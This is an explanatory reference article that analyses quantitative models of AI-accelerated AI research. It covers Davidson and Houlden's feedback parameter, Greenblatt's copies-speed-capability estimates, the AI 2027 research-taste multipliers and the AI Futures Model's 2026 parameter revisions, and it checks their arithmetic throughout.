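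A lab that moves from short to long reasoning gets better answers partly because its method is better and partly because it uses more compute on each answer. It can keep improving the method, but on fixed hardware it can use more compute per answer only by running fewer copies. Applying the factor of 1.45 assumes that the whole gain recurs with every further round of research, so this step makes r too high to the extent that past gains came from larger reasoning budgets.

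### Geniuses and crowds

A more basic objection is that some research may be beyond any number of ordinary researchers. One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's work pointed out that the evidence about r comes from adding more researchers of roughly human ability, and that there is almost no evidence about researchers far outside that range. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI systems might make discoveries in a month that no number of people working in parallel could make in the same time.

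The commenter imagined a clever person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. This person would approach problems in a way nobody had tried, and might easily find ideas that were almost out of reach for everyone else. The historical record shows how quickly ordinary researchers used up the ideas that were easy for them, so it would be a poor guide to how many easy ideas remained for this person. The same could be true each time a lab built a system more intelligent than any before it.

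Davidson agreed that much of the progress, probably most of it, would come from greater intelligence and not from more copies or faster thinking. He replied that the method only compares researchers who are close in ability, where an exchange rate makes sense, and then chains those comparisons together, so it never has to compare a genius directly with a crowd. In his example, a researcher one standard deviation more productive than average is equivalent to three average researchers working in parallel, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 50% faster. If each further standard deviation also makes progress 50% faster, a genius who makes research ten times as fast is between five and six standard deviations above average. The model represents that genius as about 500 ordinary researchers (own calculation), even if no number of them could do the same work.

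This depends on two assumptions that Davidson calls unrealistic. One is that gains in intelligence can be converted into copies, and the other is that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there are. He hopes the errors roughly cancel. Unlimited returns would be absurd for literal copies but are reasonable when most of the "copies" stand for intelligence and greater intelligence keeps helping.

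The algebra partly supports him. A capability gain that multiplies the pace by m is converted into log₂(m)/p doublings of software, and converting those doublings back into pace gives m, so the parallel exponent cancels out if the modeller uses the same exponent in both directions. Davidson and Houlden's simulations draw p from a range of 0.15 to 0.6, but the conversion factor behind their central estimate stays at 2. With that factor, a tenfold gain in effective compute would speed up research twofold at the bottom of the range and 16-fold at the top, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find (own calculation). Much of that difference is unjustified, since smarter researchers shouldn't become so much more valuable just because copies crowd one another less.

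The errors also don't cancel when a lab actually runs more copies. If it used all of its software gains to run more instances of the same AI, the model would still apply the unlimited returns that Davidson defends only for greater intelligence.

Even for intelligence, a constant return at each step is a guess. Davidson thought the argument about untouched ideas might make returns above the human range larger than those within it. Comparing the tenth-best researcher in a field with the best could help test this, because the best has fewer rivals to reach the easy ideas first. He guessed that such comparisons would raise the estimate. Greenblatt finds it plausible that returns fall steeply just beyond the human range, even though the best researchers at AI companies seem to be far more productive than the typical one.

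### Greenblatt's division into copies, speed and capability

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025) separates literal copies from gains in speed and quality. Greenblatt guesses that once AI matches the best human researchers, a tenfold gain in effective compute from better algorithms would yield three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession, such as moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. For an AI that is already the best, a tenfold improvement in rank means a further step as large as the one from tenth-best to best.

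Greenblatt's median forecast was a millionfold gain in the first year after full automation. He starts with 20,000 parallel instances, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and running at 50 times human speed, which already includes a factor of two from adjusting runtime compute to the task or handing some work to a cheaper, faster model. After the millionfold gain, 20 million instances would run at 200 times human speed, and their rank would improve about a hundred-millionfold.

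He prefers to measure capability in standard deviations because rank seems to understate progress far above the human level. On that scale, a tenfold gain equals about 1.2 standard deviations, though this estimate is very uncertain. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, and the AI systems would end up about six standard deviations above that person.

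The evidence for these numbers is thin. On exams with known human score distributions, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, and Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's successive reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each gained about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, with what he thinks was roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest larger gains, of two to six standard deviations, but he gives them less weight. Reasoning models also do better with more inference compute, which may explain some of the improvement from o1-preview to o3.

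Greenblatt later clarified that if a lab aimed only at capability and ignored speed and cost, he would expect a tenfold gain to yield 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1.2 it yields alongside extra copies and speed. The difference is small because many algorithmic advances make a model cheaper or faster without making it more capable. He also said that he had mostly neglected innovations that improve skill at a much higher inference cost, and that these could make the trade-offs very different.

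On Greenblatt's figures, capability would have to account for a factor of a hundred million in the growth of Davidson and Houlden's "software" (own calculation). A millionfold gain in effective compute is about 20 doublings, and a conversion factor of 2 makes that 40 doublings of software, equivalent to a trillion times as many copies. Greenblatt attributes a factor of a thousand to actual copies. His fourfold increase in speed accounts for another factor of ten, because under Davidson and Houlden's exponents it doubles the pace of research, as ten times as many copies would.

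### Checking the conversion

The commenter's question about geniuses led Davidson to check how much capability matters under his assumptions. He found that with his median parameters, a tenfold gain in effective compute makes research about four times as fast. Those parameters include a conversion factor of 2 and a parallel exponent of 0.3, and 10^(2 × 0.3) is about 4 (own calculation).

Davidson then estimated the same quantity by combining a survey of AI lab researchers, carried out for the AI 2027 forecast, with Greenblatt's figures for effective compute. He got only 1.5. From the survey he had used 2.5, the estimated speed-up from replacing a lab's actual staff with top researchers. A commenter noticed that this was the wrong number, because the actual staff already include some top researchers, but a better AI model improves every copy at once. Davidson should have used 6.25, the estimated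 speed-up from replacing a lab of only median researchers with one of only top researchers. When he corrected this, he got 2.2.

Davidson and Houlden's other assumptions are enough to retrace the calculation. They assume that the median technical employee at a frontier AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. If each tenfold gain in effective compute improves rank 20-fold, getting from there to the top takes 2.3 tenfold gains. A total speed-up of 6.25 then works out to a factor of 2.2 per tenfold gain, and the original speed-up of 2.5 to a factor of 1.5. Using Greenblatt's standard deviations instead of ranks, with a gap of three between the median employee and the best few, gives 2.1 (own calculations).

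Before the correction, at 1.5, doubling effective compute would speed up research by 13%, less than the 23% from doubling the number of copies. Davidson thought it seemed wrong that a better model would be worth less than a second copy of the old one. At the corrected value of 2.2, the gain is 27%, slightly more than from doubling the copies (own calculation).

Taken alone, a figure of 2.2 would imply a conversion factor of about 1.1 instead of 2 (own calculation). But it covers only improved capability, while Greenblatt's tenfold gain also includes three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed, which Davidson noted would narrow the gap. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, the extra copies speed up research by a factor of 1.39 and the extra speed by 1.12, so the combined speedup is 3.4, which corresponds to a conversion factor of 1.8 (own calculation). That is close to the chosen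 value of 2 and to the 1.7 from the toy experiments. The commenter who found the mistake thought that even without this adjustment, four would fall within a reasonable 90% range.

The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on Greenblatt's rough guesses and on the survey figure of 6.25, which comes from researchers' answers about hypothetical labs.

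## Research taste multipliers in the AI 2027 forecast

The survey figure of 6.25 comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which gives researcher quality a separate number instead of converting it into copies. The forecast estimated how quickly AI would advance once it could do all of an AI company's coding. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. With no growth in training compute, the forecast's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was about a year. A successor model replaced the forecast in December 2025.

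### Milestones and multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means thinking of experiments, choosing which to run and interpreting the results. Research taste is skill at selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first, because more training data exists for coding and code is easier to check than a judgement about what to study.

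In the AI 2027 forecast, each further speedup in coding helps less because the lab still has to wait for experiments to run. Choosing experiments that are ten times as valuable, however, makes progress ten times as fast.

The AI 2027 forecast has four AI capability milestones. Each has a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI at that level than with no AI help.

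| Milestone | Ability | Multiplier | Median time to the next milestone without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no wait at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the company's best researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beats the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median | 250 | 95 years |
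| Artificial superintelligence | Beats the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

To estimate calendar time, AI 2027 divides the time people would need by the multiplier, which rises exponentially from one milestone to the next. This reduces the 19 years people would need between the second and third milestones to about four months. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the results are very sensitive to these inputs and that the multipliers came from surveys and rough calculations.

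The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is a guess based on what a lab would do with almost unlimited coding labour. The lab could temporarily give all its compute to its best project, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they waste compute, and test more variables at once. These gains came to 5.8 after a small deduction for the blind spots that copies of one AI share, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

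Events so far are compatible with the bottom of this scale. In AI 2027, just before February 2027, OpenBrain's older model can double the pace of algorithmic progress and its newest can triple it. METR's tentative estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is close to this, at a roughly doubled pace with most of the increase due to AI. The larger multipliers are harder to check because they require much better research taste than the newest model has at that point in the scenario, when it matches only a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist.

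### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher is as good as the company's best human researcher and completes tasks 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier in three ways, one of which was to start from the superhuman coder and list what superhuman AI researchers would add.

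| Factor | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 |
| More flexible priorities | 1.5 to 3 |
| Debugging experiment designs and stopping early | 1.5 to 3 |
| Still smaller experiments | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better taste through quantity | 2 to 8 |
| Better taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 |

Together these factors give a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. This felt too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland, who relied on the other two methods.

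Multiplying the two taste factors may count the same gain twice. A lab can improve its taste by using more researchers to think through each decision, for example by having many AIs propose experiments and criticise one another's proposals, or by using researchers with better judgement. But both help the lab avoid the same bad experiments. If one excellent researcher would already have rejected a poor idea, thirty more reviewers add little. Multiplying the factors assumes that having more researchers improves taste by the same proportion whether those researchers are excellent or average.

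At the midpoints of their ranges, quantity multiplies progress by 4 and quality multiplies it by 2.7, for a combined factor of 11. If the two gains overlapped completely and only the larger one counted, the total would fall from 417 to about 150. Without taste, it would still be 38 (own calculations). Double counting in taste therefore explains only part of the gap between 417 and 25, so some of the other factors must also overlap or be too large.

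Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that give a rough check on the value of extra thought. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked to imagine that AI had automated their company, and to estimate how much it would help if the AIs spent more time thinking about how to run the best experiments. Two expected the experimental part of a project to go only 10–15% faster. Two others expected it to go at least twice as fast, with upper estimates of four and five times. The fifth expected a smaller speedup than the 1.5 to 2 times they would gain from eliminating bugs. One interviewee argued that many people are already excellent at selecting experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get.

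These answers are the closest thing in the forecast's evidence to a reasoning-budget estimate, although the question did not specify how much more the AIs would think. The range of 2 to 8 for quantity also seems optimistic, since at least two of the five answers were far below it.

The second method starts with the company's existing staff and changes one thing at a time. If everyone works 30 times as fast on the same hardware, each hour of thinking has a thirtieth of the compute behind it. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would reduce their pace to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier AI research depends more on compute, and they extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. The rest of the calculation is:

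speed: 30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

total: 7 (speed) × 3 (copies) × 2.5 (competence) × about ½ (less diversity) ≈ 26

The forecast's extrapolation contains a small error, because its formula gives 26% and a speed factor of nearly 8. The adjustment to the poll has a larger effect: the unadjusted 60% would have given a speed factor of 14 and doubled the final answer (own calculations).

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the factor of 3 for copies by brainstorming. It is close to the 2.8 that Davidson and Houlden's exponents give for 30 times as many copies, while the factor of 7 for speed is somewhat above the 5.5 those exponents give. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of uses for the extra copies includes putting 30 times more thought into designing each experiment and thinking more carefully about the results. The factor of 3 therefore already includes better taste through quantity, along with every other benefit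 of more copies, whereas the first method put taste through quantity alone at about 4.

The third method uses the same five interviews. The interviewees imagined 30 AI copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast, and estimated how fast AI would progress overall. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the mean because roughly half of AI progress comes from growing training compute, which the AIs would not speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 to get 24, because the interviewees had imagined copies of the whole staff and not only of the best researchers.

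That number depends heavily on one optimistic interviewee, who expected 60 years of progress in three. Without that answer, the geometric mean would be 3.5 and the multiplier about 17 (own calculation). Forethought warns that the interviewers found all five interviewees through their own professional networks, and that the interviewees' views probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

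Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so closely, and they chose 25. The agreement is weaker than it looks because both methods multiply by the same 2.5, so an error in that number would affect them equally. Only the second method makes a deduction for less diversity, although copies of the best researcher would share the same blind spots in both. With the same deduction, the third method gives about 12 (own calculation). Both 90% intervals, 8 to 139 and 5 to 112, include 12 and 25.

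The interviewees also estimated the gains from individual changes, such as fewer bugs and better priorities. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these together and got about 14, nearly three times the interviewees' direct estimate. They had overshot in the same way with their own list. People may overrate each item when they consider it alone, or the items may overlap. Either way, adding a factor for longer reasoning would probably make an itemised estimate too high unless the modeller reduced the others.

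### The survey behind the competence factor

The 6.25 is the median of eight answers that Kokotajlo and Lifland collected between November 2024 and March 2025 from friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before seeing any answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed that an all-best company would be four times as fast as an all-median one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 2.5 for replacing a company's actual staff by assuming that the actual staff are halfway between the all-median and all-best versions. Since these are multipliers, halfway means that going from all-median to actual staff multiplies the pace by the same amount as going from actual to all-best staff. That amount is the square root of the multiplier for going from all-median to all-best staff, which is 2.5.

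The halfway point is an assumption rather than a survey result. If a lab's best researchers already choose the direction for everyone else, the actual company could be much closer to one staffed entirely by researchers of that quality. Replacing the remaining staff would then give a multiplier of less than 2.5.

The median answer for experiment selection (research taste) alone was a factor of 3.25. If the two kinds of skill multiply, implementation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9 (own calculation), and taste would explain about two thirds of the difference on a logarithmic scale. The answers came from eight friends, a small and unrepresentative sample.

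The survey also compares people who have similar amounts of time to think. It is evidence of the value of better judgement, but it doesn't show whether a median researcher could get the same quality of judgement by thinking for ten times as long. Modelers need to know this to specify a reasoning-budget term.

### Extrapolating beyond the best humans

Above a multiplier of 25, the forecast relies almost entirely on its factor of 3.25 for the gap between the median and best researchers. By definition, the step to a superintelligent AI researcher covers two gaps of that size, so Kokotajlo and Lifland square 3.25 to get about 10, then multiply 25 by 10 to get 250. They estimate that the next step, to superintelligence, is somewhat larger and would add a factor of about 18. They reduce this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives 2,000.

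Because the number of copies and their speed relative to humans stay the same throughout, the 80-fold rise from 25 to 2,000 comes entirely from better research ability. It is equivalent to multiplying by the median-to-best gap 3.7 more times. Squaring the gap also magnifies any error in it. If the true gap in taste were 2 instead of 3.25, the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher would be 100, and if it were 5, the multiplier would be 625 (own calculations).

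Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at experiment selection alone. Their main reason is that human ability shows no sign of levelling off near the top. They guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the company's best researcher has about 3 times the taste of its median researcher. They argue that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were at the limit. They speculate that the population of perhaps a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher. AIs could then go further, because their designs can vary in more ways than human brains do.

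This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling exactly at the human maximum, but it gives little reason to choose 1,000 over 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the reasoning highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore. Their one-year forecast would still be possible with a much lower ceiling than they assume. A ceiling of 100 would allow the 80-fold improvement that leads to superintelligence, while a ceiling of 30 would stop the multiplier at 750 (own calculation).

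*When Decades Become Days*, a critical essay on the scenario, describes how a speed-up of 2,500 could come from choosing experiments that teach ten times as much, learning five times as much from each one, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them and using 25 times less compute per experiment. The essay calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. Choosing better experiments and learning more from them together provide a factor of 50, similar to what the forecast requires from taste.

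*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to multiplying such factors at all. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. AI research includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and the essay's author doubts that better experiments can make up for every slow part. In the discussion that followed, he or she accepted that this objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, since a superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at nearly all of this work. Another of the essay's criticisms holds up better. The forecast is a long series of guesses, each dependent on the one before, so the final number deserves much less confidence than any single step.

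Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions also imply a much higher r than Davidson and Houlden's. They suppose that AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher after about ten years of human research at the 2025 level, and its best researcher after five more. Between those two points, cumulative research grows by half, or 0.58 doublings, while the speed-up from AI grows about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing the second number by the first gives an r of about 4. This r is based on doublings in the pace of research rather than doublings of software, but the two definitions are equivalent in Davidson and Houlden's law of motion if the human workforce is fixed (own calculation).

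Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the gap between 4 and 1.2 to new capabilities, which they think Davidson's conversion factor of 2 undervalues. Efficiency studies usually measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old AI system. Measuring instead how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new system could give a far larger number. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. The example supports a higher conversion factor but doesn't show how much higher. Their figure of 4 depends on the guess of five years, for which their 80% interval is 1 to 25. At the ends of that interval, r would be about 17 and 1.3 (own calculation), the lower of which is close to Davidson and Houlden's figure.

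### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland define every AI milestone to include a thirtyfold advantage in numbers and speed, so labs in the forecast can't choose to run fewer AI researchers that each think for longer.

The definitions allow an agent to use an unstated amount of compute for reasoning. Speed is measured in finished tasks rather than tokens, and an "agent" may consist of several copies of a model, such as when they make many attempts in parallel and the best is kept. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. That is four copies per coder, although a footnote gives an average of roughly eight. Either way, this ratio is part of the description of Agent-3, and the forecast does not estimate the effect of doubling it.

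The compute supplement lets a lab choose only between running more copies and running them faster. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that 1,000 of the specialised inference chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The faster option generates only a fifteenth as many tokens in total (own calculation), because small batches use the hardware less efficiently. Dean expects labs to choose something in between, with the number of copies doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 over 2027 and their speed rising from 230 to 430 tokens a second. Dean mentions that labs will also use more inference compute per task as they adopt more elaborate scaffolding, but does not estimate the benefit separately.

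In the forecast's second method, running 30 times as many copies triples the pace of research. At that rate, a lab that ran a tenth as many copies would halve its pace. If the lab gave each remaining copy ten times the reasoning budget, the longer reasoning would have to double what the lab gets from its research to break even. That doubling is about 60% of the way from median to best taste on a logarithmic scale (own calculations). The comparison is imprecise because the tripling already includes the benefit of extra copies thinking harder about each experiment.

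AI 2027 does use longer reasoning to improve quality, but it does so in training, through a method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first spends far more compute on each problem, by letting the model think for longer or by running many copies and keeping only the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach the same answers with less compute, and repeats the process. OpenBrain's research benefits from the longer thinking when it uses the newly trained model.

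## Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025, research taste rises continuously as AI becomes more capable. The speed of takeoff follows from the model's equations rather than from a fixed list of multipliers. The AI Futures Project introduced the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which contrasts it with Davidson and Houlden's approach. The project's forecasters expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, and consider the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste.

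The model uses the same equations in all three of its stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human researchers. An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff while using 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher has the taste of a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best. Neither definition includes the thirtyfold advantages in numbers and speed that AI 2027 built into its milestones.

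### From coding labour to software growth

One reader talked the model through with its developers and summarised the equations in the discussion of the post. A company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. On each coding task, human and AI labour add together:

labour on a task = human labour + η × compute for AI coders

η is the amount of coding that AI delivers per unit of compute. It is zero until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires, and then grows as a power of effective compute. The model spreads people and AI compute optimally across tasks and combines the results with a constant elasticity of substitution formula. The substitution parameter is −2, so extra work on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another. The tasks that AI can't yet do therefore limit the total.

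Coding labour then combines with compute to produce experiments:

L = (total coding labour)^λ, with λ about 0.5

X = [α · (C^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ζ = 0.65 and ρ about −0.155

X is experiment throughput, C is compute for experiments and α weights compute against labour. The exponents λ and ζ reduce the benefit of parallel coders and extra compute, respectively. Because ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much even unlimited coding labour can speed up research. This limit is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201.

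Suppose the limit is 20, about the geometric midpoint of that interval, and set L and C to 1 today. Doubling coding labour then raises throughput by 13%, and doubling experiment compute raises it by 32%. Increasing coding labour a hundredfold multiplies throughput by only 2.1 (own calculations).

The last equations bring in taste and close the loop:

research effort = T · X

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

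effective compute = training compute × S

T is the company's research taste. S is training efficiency, which is narrower than Davidson and Houlden's S because theirs also includes efficiency gains in running AI. As in their law of motion, β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. Taste multiplies experiment throughput, so doubling taste would double the company's research effort without extra labour or compute. In the example above, the company would need about 63 times as much coding labour to get the same doubling (own calculation).

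### The taste function

The model assumes that human research taste is lognormally distributed, which means that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. For someone z standard deviations above the median:

taste = 3.7^(z/3.1)

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5. A researcher two standard deviations above the median learns about 2.3 times as much as the median researcher from the same experiments (own calculation).

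AI has a position on the same scale, and that position depends on effective compute:

z = constant + slope × log(effective compute)

The constant comes from an estimate of AI's taste when it first automates coding. The slope comes from historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. It is measured in standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post by a LessWrong user who built a variant of the model. A year of progress is a fixed increase in effective compute, so if AI doubles the pace of progress, taste improves by the same amount in six months.

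Lifland's median slope was 2.1 until August 2026. If an AI started with the taste of a median researcher, a year of progress at the 2025 pace would multiply its taste by 2.4, and it would match the 99.9th percentile after about a year and a half. A superintelligent AI researcher is again defined as one that beats the best human by twice the gap between best and median. It would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 3.7³, or about 51, and reaching that level would take nearly four and a half years of such progress (own calculations). The model also caps taste, which slows the later gains, but its developers consider the exponential a good approximation around the human range.

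The AI Futures Model treats a company's research taste as an average over its researchers. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, so at first it replaces only the weakest and the average hardly changes. AI with median taste would raise the average by 12%, AI one standard deviation above the median by 46%, and AI at the 99.9th percentile would more than triple it (own calculations). From that level on, the company's taste is essentially the same as the AI's.

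### Acceleration through taste alone

Once AI does all the research, better taste speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute and improves taste again. The post calls the runaway case a taste-only singularity. To find the condition for it, hold experiment throughput and training compute fixed, ignore the upper limit, and let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the law for software becomes:

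growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

Growth accelerates if m is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden's model has the same condition, with the parallel exponent in place of m.

The post measures acceleration by how long each doubling of the progress multiplier takes compared with the one before. With only taste improving:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(β/m − 1)

In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each doubling of software therefore makes further progress 24% harder but improves taste by only 19%, so growth slows by about 5%. Taste takes about four doublings of software to double, and the slowdown accumulates over them, so the next doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. Dividing m by β gives a software feedback parameter r of 0.8 for taste alone. The 20% comes from the post, and the other derived figures are my own calculations.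 Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 also counts the benefit of extra copies.

The range around this median is wide. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, m exceeds β and each doubling is faster than the last. In 17%, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up at least as sharply as in the median AI 2027 forecast. A ratio of 0.7 requires m to be slightly more than twice β (own calculation). The post attributes most of the difference from AI 2027 to the rate at which taste improves. AI 2027 had no separate estimate of this rate, and the new estimate, based on historical data, is slower.

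A fast takeoff doesn't require a taste-only singularity, because the model also includes growing compute and further gains in coding. Many simulations without one still reach superintelligence quickly. The median simulation took five years to get there from automated coding, but Lifland's median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland shortened the model's estimate mainly because it leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. METR's simpler model has no superhuman taste, yet in most of its simulations AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035. Taste matters most for the time from automated coding to superintelligence, which is very sensitive to the slope.

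In the simulations, fast coding progress is also linked with fast takeoff. Among those in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the median AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the developers deliberately correlated how quickly coding and taste improve. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right, since a later takeoff would start with far more compute.

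### Averages, extrapolation and stale knowledge

The reader who summarised the equations doubted the model's assumption that a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. In the model, the top 0.3% of researchers contribute about 1% of the total (own calculation). In a real lab they may matter far more because they set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that the average should be replaced but ran out of time to do it. A more faithful version would need a separate compute budget for each person and AI. The model also omits the possibility that humans and AI have complementary strengths in judgement.

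If the best researchers already set a lab's direction, AI that matched them would add much less than the threefold gain that the average implies. The condition for acceleration would not change, because it applies once AI has replaced everyone, when the average no longer matters.

The extrapolation beyond the best humans affects that condition directly. The same reader had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the developers replied that the model's upper limit slows growth at high levels, and pointed to a survey with 12 respondents. The developers used the answers to compare the gain in taste per standard deviation near the top of the human range with the gain per standard deviation across the whole upper half. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95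 if they were thinking of 100.

The survey supports a constant gain per standard deviation among people, although the developer advised treating its results very cautiously. Nobody has data on the six standard deviations beyond the best person, and the model's result depends on that range. If each of those were worth half as much on a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher would have a taste of 14 instead of 51. With Lifland's median values, m would fall to 0.124 above the human range, and each doubling of taste would take almost three times as long as the one before (own calculations).

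Another commenter objected to treating taste as a general ability. On this view, taste is a set of learned rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and researchers can acquire it only by running experiments or by learning from those who did. They build up a stock of these rules, which become less useful as discoveries move research into new areas. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a head start, but wouldn't help it keep up once research moved on.

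In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, a doubling of effective compute improves taste by the same proportion regardless of how many experiments produced the doubling. Under the commenter's account, a lab with fixed hardware would gain experience at a limited rate while its software improved faster and faster, so its taste would become outdated fastest when progress was most rapid. Better algorithms might offset this by learning more from each experiment. The commenter considered this sample efficiency central and didn't claim to know how quickly taste becomes outdated. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the slope stays constant in a very fast takeoff, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of it.

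A related worry is that skilled AI researchers could change the experiment equation by using less compute per experiment or coordinating better than people do, which would reduce the penalty for working in parallel. The developers agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have different penalties. Using the same penalty would make the model's predicted progress too slow, whereas weaker returns beyond the human range or stale knowledge would make it too fast.

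### The 2026 revisions and forecasts

In April 2026, the first update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had been improving faster at long coding tasks. The changes it listed concerned coding, and it left research taste unchanged.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the taste parameters that August. Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his multiplier for top researchers from 3.7 to 4, in response to a then unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) apparently described the same evaluation later. Halstead, who was publishing his parameters for the first time, also drew on the evaluation. Kokotajlo's slope was already higher, and he left his estimates unchanged.

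The table compares the forecasters' medians. The last two columns were calculated for this reference, except for the 20% in the first row. The calculations scale m with each forecaster's taste parameters but keep β and the 2025 growth of effective compute at Lifland's December values, so they show only the effect of taste, not each person's full forecast.

| Forecaster | Slope | Top researcher's taste | Yearly gain in AI taste at the 2025 pace | Each doubling compared with the last |
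|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4-fold | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8-fold | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6-fold | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | About 4 | 3.8-fold | 11% shorter |

Lifland's small revisions remove about two thirds of the slowdown. The other two sets of estimates fall on the opposite side of the threshold from Lifland's, so the three colleagues disagree about whether taste alone would make progress accelerate, even though they share a model and have seen the same evaluation.

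A structural change in August instead made takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The original model applied each software improvement to the leading AI as soon as researchers found it. The revised one simulates the training run that a company needs before its best model benefits. Halstead suspected that the model still omitted similar delays, and in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and expert-level AI. The median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

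METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months after these forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret it as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

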